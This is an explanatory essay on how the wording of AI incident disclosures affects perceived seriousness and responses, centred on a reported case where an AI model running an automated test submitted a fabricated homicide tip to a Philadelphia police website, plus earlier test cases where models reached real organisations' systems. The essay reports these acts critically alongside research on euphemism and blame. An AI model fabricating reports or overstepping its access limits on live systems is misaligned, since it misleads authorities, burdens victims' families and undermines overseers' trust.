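# How the wording of AI incident disclosures affects how serious they seem and what is done about them

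## What an AI incident disclosure says and who describes it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some public incident databases also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A company makes a disclosure when it tells the public about an incident, and gives a notification when it writes directly to the affected party or a regulator. Police, officials, reporters and database editors then describe the same event in their own words, and their versions can differ considerably in how bad they make it sound. It is less obvious whether these differences change how serious people think the failure is, or what anyone does about it. The evidence comes from psychology, journalism, law and fields with longer experience of rating accidents.

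On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. According to *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), a Reuters story published by CP24, it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the site's form and described a sighting that never happened. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police centre that vets such reports. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October.

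That report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), puts the tip in a category described as Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Philadelphia police put out a statement the same day. They called the submission a "false homicide tip", according to the headline of CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The department also objected that the model had presented "fabricated information" as coming from someone who knew about a killing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

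Both descriptions are true, but Anthropic's category would cover a model that submitted a tax return too early, whereas the police wording fits only incidents like this one. However, the company's report also printed the text of the tip, so anyone who read past the summary could see what the model had made up.

A euphemism is a milder term used in place of a more direct one. A dysphemism is a harsher term used in place of a neutral one, such as "death tax" for "estate tax" (Grammarphobia, *On dysphemism and euphemism*, 2016). The linguist Keith Allan (2012) adds orthophemism, the plain term between the two. In all three, the word changes but must still refer to the same thing. "Bogus tip" meets this requirement as a substitute for "false tip", but "sensitive form" does not quite meet it, because a reader who sees only that phrase does not know that the form contained a falsehood.

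That wider kind of difference is one of frame, meaning the choice of which parts of an event to stress, which affects what cause, culprit and remedy come to mind. The standard account is *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), which reduces the idea to selection and salience. A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable or memorable, and in doing so may define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all of these. For Anthropic, the problem was a model that shows what the company calls "persistence", working around a restriction instead of stopping. The remedy is then to change the training, which the company said it was doing. For the police, the problem was false information in a homicide inquiry and a company that took too long to notice and report it, which calls for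 better safeguards and quicker notice.

Entman argued that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. He used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a document does not prove that it influenced anybody, because how much a piece of information stands out depends on what readers already believe as well as on the text.

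### Who describes an incident, and what they want from the description

The company usually describes the incident first and knows the most about it. It wants to appear open, limit the damage to its reputation and avoid giving attackers ideas. Anthropic wrote that it left out the names of the organisations involved because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Any of these motives can lead a company to write the same short, general sentence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones were behind it.

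The affected party wants to know what to check. Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then searched the website's records, found the tip and confirmed that nobody had acted on it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The date and the website's name were more useful for that search than any description of the incident's seriousness. The department also cared about how the incident was described, and referred in its statement to "real victims, grieving families".

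A regulator needs words that connect to a legal duty. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force at the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the cases in Anthropic's report as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both adjectives are open to argument. CP24 reported that the model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nobody had explicitly barred it from submitting forms. Pennsylvania's law against false reports to police applies to "a person" who knowingly makes one, so it is unclear whether it covers a model.

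CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) covers the legal demands for information that the agency sent in mid-October. The FTC had opened a probe into both companies by 30 September, before the report came out, so the order of events can't show whether the strong wording or the company's mild wording prompted the demands.

Reporters want a story quickly, and they described this incident in different ways. The Associated Press wrote that the model "submitted a false tip" and repeated the company's adjective, "unintended". Reuters used "rogue AI" and "bogus tip". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, described the police as furious in its headline, while the department itself called the delay "unacceptable". News reports can also introduce small errors. Anthropic had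 written that it briefed the White House about the cases, but the Agence France-Presse version carried by The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations "impacted".

Incident trackers are public databases that collect and classify AI incidents so that they can be compared. Many draw their raw material from press reports. One such tracker is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the tracker uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A reporter's choice of verb can therefore end up in entries that look like standardized data.

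The public hears about an incident last and can check almost none of what it is told. Most people want to know whether the failure affects them and whether to keep trusting the product, and many will have only a headline to judge by.

### Five choices in a disclosure

The writer of an AI incident disclosure chooses a verb for the event and decides whether and how to say who or what acted, what caused the event, how serious the harm was and how sure they are.

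Of the wording choices in a disclosure, naming the actor is the one readers most often expect companies to avoid. Agentive wording names who or what acted ("the agent deleted the records"), while "records were lost" does not. Anthropic made Claude the subject in each of its four categories of behaviour. Naming the model is only one option, though, because people designed the test and let the model act on live websites, and a sentence about Claude leaves them out.

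The main distinction in cause is between an operational failure, which comes from setup, access or procedure, and an alignment failure, in which the model acts against what its developers or users intended. One record can include both explanations, as with an earlier set of Anthropic incidents in which models reached the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), presents the models as the culprits in its title, while its AI-generated summary attributes the incidents to "misconfigured test environments".

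How severe a harm is depends on the standard used to judge it. Anthropic rated its October cases "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the earlier ones. That may well be right, but the rating doesn't cover how severe they were from other perspectives, such as a homicide detective's.

An invented example makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose a clinic's AI scheduling agent, told to remove duplicate bookings, deletes 400 genuine ones. Staff restore most of them, but 20 patients miss their visits. The supplier suspects a wrong permission setting and is still checking.

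| Choice | Soft | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | were affected | deleted | wiped out |
| Actor | nobody | the scheduling agent | a rogue AI |
| Cause | a configuration issue | probably a wrong permission setting | defiance of orders |
| Size of harm | limited impact | 400 bookings, 20 missed visits | hundreds of patients abandoned |
| Certainty | "may have" on everything | "probably" on the cause alone | no doubt about anything |

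In full, the soft sentence reads: "Some bookings may have been affected by a configuration issue, with limited impact on patients." The plain one reads: "Our scheduling agent deleted 400 genuine bookings, probably because of a wrong permission setting, and 20 patients missed their visits." The harsh one reads: "A rogue AI defied orders and wiped out clinic bookings, abandoning hundreds of patients."

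The soft version hedges about both the deletion, which the supplier knows happened, and its cause, which the supplier does not know. The harsh version treats an open question as settled and gets the number of patients wrong, so it is less accurate as well as ruder. Even the plain version is slanted, because it blames a setting but leaves out who set it.

### Four things that people call euphemism

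When critics call a disclosure euphemistic, they may be objecting to a mild word, an omitted fact, a late notice or honest uncertainty. Each objection needs different evidence and a different remedy.

A euphemism, in the strict sense, changes the tone of a disclosure but not the facts it gives. For example, the supplier might write that the agent "removed" 400 genuine bookings. The word is a euphemism if replacing it with a plainer one, such as "deleted", tells the reader nothing new. This is the part of a disclosure's wording that experiments can isolate, by giving different readers the same facts in different terms.

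Omission fails that check. If a supplier has already counted 20 missed visits but reports only "limited impact", readers cannot recover the number by rephrasing the disclosure. They lack the fact even when the omission has a good reason, such as the one Anthropic gave for leaving out names.

Police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip. By the dates in the case, Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the department. The 72 days were a fault in monitoring, and only the nine days were a decision about disclosure. Late notice is a separate problem from wording, because a blunt letter on 7 October would have been just as late.

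Honest uncertainty can look just like evasion in writing. In October, Anthropic wrote of the cases "identified to date". In its account of the earlier security tests, it wrote that its reviewers had stopped the tests after finding transcripts in which Claude "may have accessed" something it should not have reached. Either phrase could be a precise report of what the company knew that day or a hedge around something it already knew. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone. They need a record of who knew what and when, and such a record often comes out much later or never.

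A style guide could address mild wording, a list of required facts could address omissions, and a deadline could address lateness. These remedies also interfere with each other. With a shorter deadline, companies write when they know less, so their notices will contain more phrases like "may have" and seem milder.

### What counts as an incident

Someone has to decide that an event was an AI incident before its seriousness can be debated. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD that drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws, gives the most widely shared definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm of one of four kinds. A serious AI incident is one in which the harm is graver.

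| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | injury or harm to health | death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | disruption | serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | serious violation or serious breach |
| Property, communities, environment | harm | serious harm |

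An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a near miss. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

Apart from death and irreversibility, the right-hand column mostly repeats the left with the word "serious" added. So the definition relies on the same adjective that people dispute in press statements, and does not define it. Perset and Aranda call seriousness highly dependent on context, allow each jurisdiction to define it differently and leave its assessment for further discussion.

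The Philadelphia tip is hard to classify under this scheme. It is most naturally a near miss, and therefore a hazard, because no one was hurt, nothing stopped working and no detective followed a false lead. One could call it an incident, since the paper counts disinformation among the harms to rights, but that is a stretch for a message that sat in a spam folder. The tip clearly counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a separate public tracker that includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" (quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

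Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and that databases with different definitions will capture different events. Legal definitions are narrower still and are tied to reporting duties. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, a question that severity labels can't be used to answer. Anthropic's October report covers four categories of behaviour, each with its own cases on different websites. A database editor could reasonably enter it once, four times or once per website, and the yearly total would change accordingly. The OECD writes on the front page of its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but whether that is true depends on choices like these.

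## Experiments on soft and blunt wording

A critic who objects to a mild word, rather than a missing fact or a late notice, is making a claim that psychologists can test, usually with vignette experiments. A researcher writes two short accounts of an event that differ only in the wording of interest, and a computer randomly assigns each participant one version. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how wrong the act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in temperament, politics and everything else. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would normally produce, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

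Researchers often express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen reader of the blunter text will give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the softer text about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

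### Labels for an act

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) swapped single terms in short statements about what somebody did. In one statement, Emily worked at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse". Other pairs were "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", and "neutralizing" and "killing". People viewed an action more favourably when the statement used the more agreeable term. There were four studies with 1,906 US residents, according to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, an article by Kara-Yakoubian (2021) on the psychology news site PsyPost.

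In the fourth study, some participants also received facts about the event. The choice of term still affected their judgments, but less. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the fewer details people have, the more a speaker's wording sways them. If that holds for incident reports, Anthropic's phrase "sensitive form" would have swayed people who read only the summary more than those who also read the text of the false tip.

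These studies compared an agreeable term with a disagreeable one, without an accepted neutral term as a baseline. They therefore measure the difference between two descriptions but cannot show how much of it comes from softening and how much from harshening. Most readers would attribute the gap between "killing" and "neutralizing" to the softer term. "Slaughterhouse" is harder to judge because it is both the ordinary word and the one a campaigner would choose.

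Walker and colleagues also studied how people see speakers who use these descriptions. Participants judged both kinds of description to be largely truthful and quite distinct from lies, and they rated people who used them as more trustworthy and moral than liars. But a comparison with liars doesn't show how a company that uses "unintended action" instead of "false tip" would look beside one that used plain wording.

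Walker's later dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), compared slanted political phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" with a flat description of the same policy, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans trusted a speaker who used their own side's phrase more than one who used the flat description, and they found speakers who used the other side's phrase untrustworthy and closed-minded. So slanted wording can reduce trust in a speaker, but mostly among people who already disagree with them. By analogy, a soft disclosure might lower customers' trust in an AI company a little and critics' trust a good deal, although nobody in these studies judged a company.

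After work on political and violent acts, Stanley and Neck turned to bribery and fraud. Their paper, *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024), reports experiments with 3,081 participants in total. Milder labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe, and participants who thought it less severe were less keen to punish the wrongdoer. The evidence that perceived severity affects the desire to punish is weaker than the evidence that labels affect perceived severity, because the experiments randomized only the labels and the link to punishment rests on a correlation in participants' answers.

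Stanley and Neck then had participants translate the euphemism back into the direct term, which reduced the effect on both judgments but did not remove it. They suggest that people start from the impression the mild label gave them and do not adjust far enough. Readers may also suspect that a writer who calls a payment something gentler before calling it a bribe knows of a mitigating circumstance. Either way, a blunt correction issued a week after a soft first notice would probably recover only part of the lost seriousness.

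*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova et al., 2026) reports a small laboratory study that recorded the brain activity of 38 people as they read news-style vignettes word by word. The last word was either direct ("to lie"), softened ("to conceal") or harmless. Participants rated the softened violations as significantly less severe. Direct words also produced a larger P600, an electrical response between half a second and a second after a word appears, which researchers associate with reassessing what a sentence means. An earlier response, the N400, did not reliably differ. These results suggest that readers take in a softened word as easily as a direct one, and that the wording affects their judgement later, when they weigh up what happened.

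In that study, the softened vignettes were rated only modestly less inappropriate than the direct ones. Before the main experiment, 50 other people rated all the vignettes on a three-point scale, and the averages were 2.01 for the softened versions and 2.14 for the direct ones. The softened and direct words also do not always mean the same thing, because a person can conceal a fact by staying silent, whereas lying requires a false statement.

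### When a softer label also removes a fact

That second problem is most visible in research on companies. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, recruited 680 people through a French online platform. Each person read six accounts of either bad or good corporate conduct, in either plain or euphemistic terms, with 170 people in each of the four groups. Participants rated each act from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and indicated whether they would sign a petition about it. The table gives the results for bad conduct.

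| Plain version | Euphemistic version | Ethics rating, plain and euphemistic | Would sign against, plain and euphemistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| polluted the river | discharged effluents in the river | 1.18, 1.08 | 84%, 84% |
| spread sewage sludge on farmland | spread biosolids on farmland | 2.35, 3.18 | 48%, 35% |
| fired several employees | invited them to continue their careers in more promising sectors | 3.52, 4.71 | 11%, 6% |
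| paid a bribe of €200,000 | paid a soft commission of €200,000 | 1.56, 2.00 | 53%, 50% |
| contract with a supplier that employs young children | contract with a supplier that hires young employees under the legal working age | 1.18, 1.76 | 80%, 65% |
| used moral harassment to make staff resign without compensation | had to increase professional constraints, which led to voluntary departures | 1.11, 3.00 | 81%, 28% |

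The fall from 81 to 28 percent in the last row is striking, but it is poor evidence about euphemism. The plain sentence describes the company's strategy and its motive, which is to get rid of people without paying them. The soft sentence omits both and adds that the company "had to" act. A reader who saw only the soft sentence could not work out what the company had done, so the fall mostly reflects the missing information.

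The bribery pair is a much cleaner comparison because the amount, the officials and the contract stay the same and only the name of the payment changes. The rating rose by less than half a point and stayed near the bottom of the scale. The share of people willing to sign fell by three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. "Biosolids" also refers to the same material as "sewage sludge" and had a larger effect, perhaps because many people don't know the word. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that paired phrases can overlap only partly in meaning, and that euphemisms may work partly because they leave people unsure what a company actually did.

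Readers judged one euphemism, "discharged effluents", slightly more harshly than "polluted", by a tenth of a point, perhaps because "effluents" sounds dirty. Farrow and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Gernsbacher and others, in which people viewed disabled individuals more negatively when the text described them as having special needs than when it named a disability. A term that writers adopt to soften something can pick up the bad associations of what it stands for. This could happen to "unintended action" if enough AI companies use it about enough incidents.

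The accounts of good conduct have the same problem in reverse. Readers gave an average rating of 5.36 to a company that "does not spread sewage sludge" and 6.37 to one that "goes beyond regulations by refraining from contaminating" farmland. The second description adds the claim that the company did more than the law required, so the two differ in content as well as wording.

Farrow and colleagues expected euphemisms not to work on people who think companies are hypocritical. They found no such pattern, except in one scenario about refusing to pay a bribe. Distrust might still protect people against corporate language, because the vignettes had an anonymous narrator. Participants were not told that the company itself had chosen the words "soft commission", so those who distrust companies had no particular reason to distrust that phrase.

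### Naming the person who did it

Other experiments keep the label for an act the same and vary only whether the wording is agentive. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. In one version she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and end with the same damage.

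Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more, at 4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale. They also said she should pay more of the $1,500 in damage, an average of $935 against $689 in the other group, or 36 percent more. Both differences have a d of just over 0.5. Nothing in the story suggests that she meant any harm, so the effect does not require a moral wrong to play down.

In the next experiment, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had scored Mrs. Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Participants who read the agentive text still made her pay more, $731 on average against $578 for those who read the non-agentive text. The panel's score had more than three times as large an effect, with the average payment rising from $426 when the score was 1 to $974 when it was 7. For AI incidents, this suggests that a credible outside rating can outweigh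 a company's phrasing without eliminating its effect.

Fausey and Boroditsky also tested wording on an event that people could watch for themselves, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Of 589 online participants, 97 percent had already heard of it. Some only read an account, while others also saw the video, either before or after reading. Readers gave Timberlake 39 percent of the blame when the account said "he unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice". They gave him 30 percent, and put more down to chance, when it said "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". They proposed an average fine of $88,818 after the first wording and $57,989 after the second. Seeing the video did not reliably weaken the effect.

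Wording did not change the fines that people proposed for the broadcaster, CBS, or for Jackson. It shifted responsibility between Timberlake and chance, while CBS's share stayed the same. This is relevant to AI disclosures because the company decides whether to make its model the subject of the sentence. If the same effect occurred there, "Claude submitted a form" would bring more blame on Claude, but not necessarily more on the people who set up the test.

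Outside the laboratory, it is harder to show that wording causes harsher judgments. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 76 percent of cases with the phrase "broke it" and 70 percent of those with "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the figures were 77 and 57 percent. The wording may have influenced the verdicts, but witnesses may also have named a culprit more readily when there plainly was one. Comparisons of real AI disclosures have the same problem, because a company may write more bluntly about a worse incident.

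Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both Mrs. Smith experiments. They published their plan first, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The original results held in a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the agentive version raised blame less and had no effect on financial liability in either experiment. Language is one possible reason, since languages differ in how often speakers name an agent when describing an accident. The use of students is a less likely reason, because the original participants were students too. FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this replication and marks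 the outcome "mixed".

Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'*, tested similar wording about a napkin in a smaller study of US undergraduates. They found the effect of wording again, but the race of the person in the story and readers' tendency to take other people's perspectives also affected blame and liability. That effect did not depend significantly on either of these factors.

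News reports about traffic are the closest everyday parallel to incident reports, because the writer often does not know who was at fault. Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues first reviewed 200 articles about crashes that involved people walking or cycling. Journalists repeatedly wrote that "a pedestrian was hit", which makes the victim the subject and leaves out the driver. The team then asked participants to read one of several versions of a story and say who was responsible (Hannigan, 2021, *Research*, Rutgers University). Readers of the standard version tended to blame the pedestrian. They were much less likely to do so when the story made the driver the subject, used "crash" instead of "accident" and did not treat the car as the actor. Because these changes were made together, the experiment could not separate their effects.

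Another version kept the crash but added statistics and a description of the road. Its readers shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and more strongly supported lower speed limits and redesigned streets. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a text changing which remedy people want, and the change came from adding information. A disclosure could do the same by reporting how many similar incidents the company has had and what the test environment allowed.

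Hannigan objects to sentences that give agency to an inanimate object, at least until self-driving cars are available. Disclosures about AI agents constantly raise the question of whether that exception applies. Few experiments have tested this kind of wording, but *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) found that the effect of making the AI the grammatical agent depended on readers' experience with AI.

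### Whether people act differently

Participants lose nothing by rating an act as a 3 instead of a 4, or by making an imaginary diner pay another $250. The petition question in the French study was also hypothetical, but wording affected the answers less consistently than it affected the ratings. Calling a dismissal an invitation to work elsewhere raised its ethics rating by more than a point, yet few people said they would sign a petition about it under either description. The bribery label changed ratings but had almost no effect on willingness to sign. Farrow and colleagues found that, in most scenarios, people who cared more about the issue were more willing to sign.

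*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) reports two studies using the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with a stranger who has no say. The stake was 50 cents of real money, and the choice was all or nothing. The instructions for different groups varied by one word. Some of the 567 participants chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "take" and "don't take", and so on for "demand", "give", "donate" and "boost". When keeping the money meant choosing "steal", 29.5 percent let the stranger have it, compared with only 5 percent when giving it away meant choosing "boost".

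Most of that difference came from the accusatory word "steal", which differed significantly from all five other verbs. "Take", "demand", "give" and "donate" did not differ significantly from one another. Capraro and Vanzo also cite five papers that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people are more generous in a "take" version of the game than in a "give" version. Mild changes in wording may therefore have little effect on behaviour even when a strongly loaded word has a large effect.

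"Steal" was also inaccurate. Participants were told that 50 cents were available, and the stranger did not own the money before the decision. Yet the word changed what people did, and when Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 others to rate each option morally, the gap between the two ratings predicted the choices in the game. This suggests that blunt wording can mislead too. A reporter who describes an AI system's error as theft or sabotage could produce a reaction that the facts do not support.

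### How far these results apply to incident reports

Nearly all the experiments above concern acts that readers already knew how to judge. Readers have a settled view of bribery, and a euphemism works, if it does, by keeping them from thinking of the payment as a bribe. They don't yet have a settled view of an AI agent that works around a restriction. Wording could matter less in that case, since there is no strong reaction for a soft term to prevent, or more, since readers know little about the event and Walker and colleagues found that wording has the most effect on people who know little. The restaurant fire is closer to a typical AI incident than bribery is, because nobody intended harm, and there the effect was moderate in English and uncertain in another language.

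The texts were also very short, and each participant usually saw one description with no identified speaker. Walker pointed out to Kara-Yakoubian that his participants judged fictional events and could not take the speaker's interests into account. By contrast, someone who followed the Philadelphia case could read the company's phrase, the police department's phrase and the tip itself on the same day. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on linguistic framing and concluded that its effects are powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. Stanley and Neck's results suggest that reframing a label helps only partly, at least when an experimenter prompts it. None of this research shows what happens when an angry victim offers a rival description.

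The participants were students and people who answer online surveys. Nobody tested regulators, insurers or detectives, whose decisions about an incident matter most and who can ask for logs. I expect labels to influence them less, because added detail shrank the effect for ordinary readers, but this is an extrapolation.

It is also hard to tell whether a wording effect is a mistake at all. Fausey and Boroditsky cite an argument by Sher and McKenzie that the alternative phrasings in such experiments often carry different information. A witness who says that Mrs. Smith toppled the candle has, in ordinary conversation, hinted that it was her fault, and a listener who picks up the hint is reasoning well. But this reasoning assumes that the witness has no stake in the matter. When the party that writes a disclosure may also have to pay for the damage, readers who take "some records were affected"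 as a sign that nobody was at fault are relying on the party they should trust least on that question.

There is also no neutral wording to measure the slant against. *Semantic prosody* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2023) reviews evidence that ordinary words take on the tone of the words they usually appear with. People are more likely to suppose that "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, is bad if something "caused" it than if something "produced" it, because English speakers mostly use "cause" for unpleasant results. Replacing every loaded verb in a disclosure would therefore still leave verbs with good or bad associations. The count of deleted bookings and missed visits is much less slanted, and adding facts was the only thing in these studies that reliably reduced the effect of wording.

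## Experiments in which an AI system is at fault

Nearly all the experiments so far put a person or a company at fault. In an AI incident, people can also blame the system itself. A disclosure can present the system as a tool that broke or as something that acted, and it isn't obvious which version leads readers to blame the company less.

### When an algorithm made the mistake

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested how people judge a brand after an error by an algorithm and after the same error by a person. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an invented finance firm, HMS Investments, and rated it on five scales, such as bad to good. Among those who read that an error had lost customers money, the average rating was 4.55 when an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 when a financial manager had. Other participants read about the firm with no error in the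 story, and their ratings were similar whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31), so a general preference for algorithms does not explain why people judged the firm less harshly after an algorithm's error.

The forgiveness also showed in how much money people gave. Another 157 people read about a retailer whose Covid-19 charity campaign had used the phrase "Chinese virus". They could give part of their $1.50 pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. People who read that algorithms had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, and those who read that managers had designed it gave 8 cents.

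Srinivasan and Abi propose that people see less agency in an algorithm, meaning less capacity to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible and think better of the brand. In a further experiment, about a car recall, participants rated an algorithm lower than employees on both agency and responsibility. But the evidence that seeing less agency leads people to assign less responsibility, and that this improves their opinion of the brand, comes from correlations among participants' answers, as does the evidence for the link to punishment in the euphemism experiments.

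These results show more about the effect of an incident's cause than the effect of its wording. A mistake by an employee and a mistake by software are different facts, so a company that truthfully reports a software mistake is not softening its disclosure. The company still has some choice of wording, because people choose, test and supervise algorithms. "An algorithm made an error" and "our managers approved a faulty algorithm" can both be true of the same failure, but participants in these experiments did not read the second description.

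One comparison isolates the effect of wording. Of 372 people who read about the losses at HMS Investments, one group learned that a "financial algorithm program" had made the error, and another that "financial algorithm program Charles" had. Opinion of the firm was lower when the program had a name, and almost as low as when a human manager was at fault. Participants could also promise part of a possible $5 bonus to a hunger charity through the firm. They offered $2.05 on average after the unnamed program's error, $1.60 after the named program's and $1.57 after the manager's.

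The table gives the average opinion of the brand in this experiment and in three others that made the algorithm seem more human. A higher number is more favourable.

| What went wrong | Algorithm, plainer version | Algorithm, more human version | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers lost money | 4.25 (no name) | 3.74 (named Charles) | 3.63 |
| users saw offensive tweets | 4.76 ("algorithms") | 4.21 ("machine learning algorithms") | 4.20 |
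| a clothing service misled customers | 3.82 (chose clothes alone) | 3.41 (chose them with the customer) | 3.37 alone, 3.48 with the customer |
| a university wrongly rejected applicants | 4.46 (misused test scores) | 3.76 (misjudged personalities) | 3.99 for scores, 4.28 for personalities |

Only the experiments in the top two rows change how the text describes the algorithm, and the second also adds an explanation that such algorithms learn from past data. The lower two change the job. In the last one, people thought worse of the university when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than when employees had, which is the opposite of the usual forgiveness for algorithms' mistakes.

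The name had a modest effect, with a d of about 0.28, roughly half the size of the effect in the restaurant fire experiment. If the name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 3% of experiments. Participants were also no more likely to think that a human had caused the error when the program had a name. This fits the theory poorly, although they might have thought Charles had something like a mind while still knowing it was a program.

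If the result holds, AI companies can expect less of this forgiveness than Srinivasan and Abi's retailers and car makers, because Claude, like Charles, is a man's first name, and chatbots learn from data, talk to customers and do work that calls for judgment. But the participants read about "algorithms" in 2020 or earlier, and people may now view AI agents quite differently.

Srinivasan and Abi also tested how a company's promised remedy affects opinion of its brand. People shown a real New York Times tweet about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles read that either an algorithm or employees had caused the defect, and that the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision. When the algorithm was at fault, opinion of the brand was lower after a promise of more human supervision (4.13) than after a promise of more technological supervision (4.71). When employees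 were at fault, opinion was lower after the promise of technological supervision. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers not to publicize human supervision of an algorithm after it fails. This advice is a problem for anyone who wants disclosures to report the actual remedy, since having a person check the system may be the right thing to do.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or characteristics to something that is not human. Critics have long argued that it misleads the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 815 US adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts covered either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation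 systems (which suggest films and products). The researchers edited each set into two versions, one with human-like language and one without. Where the human-like version said that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The two versions had nearly the same effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis that the wording matters with how well they fit the hypothesis that it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included loss of human control, job replacement, the value of safety testing, and responsibility for harm,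 for which participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself.

To check that people's views could change in a single sitting, Hou and colleagues gave 97 participants unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the articles did not change how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers. The content of a text changed opinions where its style did not, much as extra facts did in the traffic experiment.

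The result is strong evidence about background reading but weaker evidence about incident reports, because the researchers varied how people had heard AI described earlier and gave everyone the same wording in the harm scenarios. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. Ranking three parties is also a blunt measure, because a reader can come to blame the developer somewhat less without moving it down a place. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over repeated exposure.

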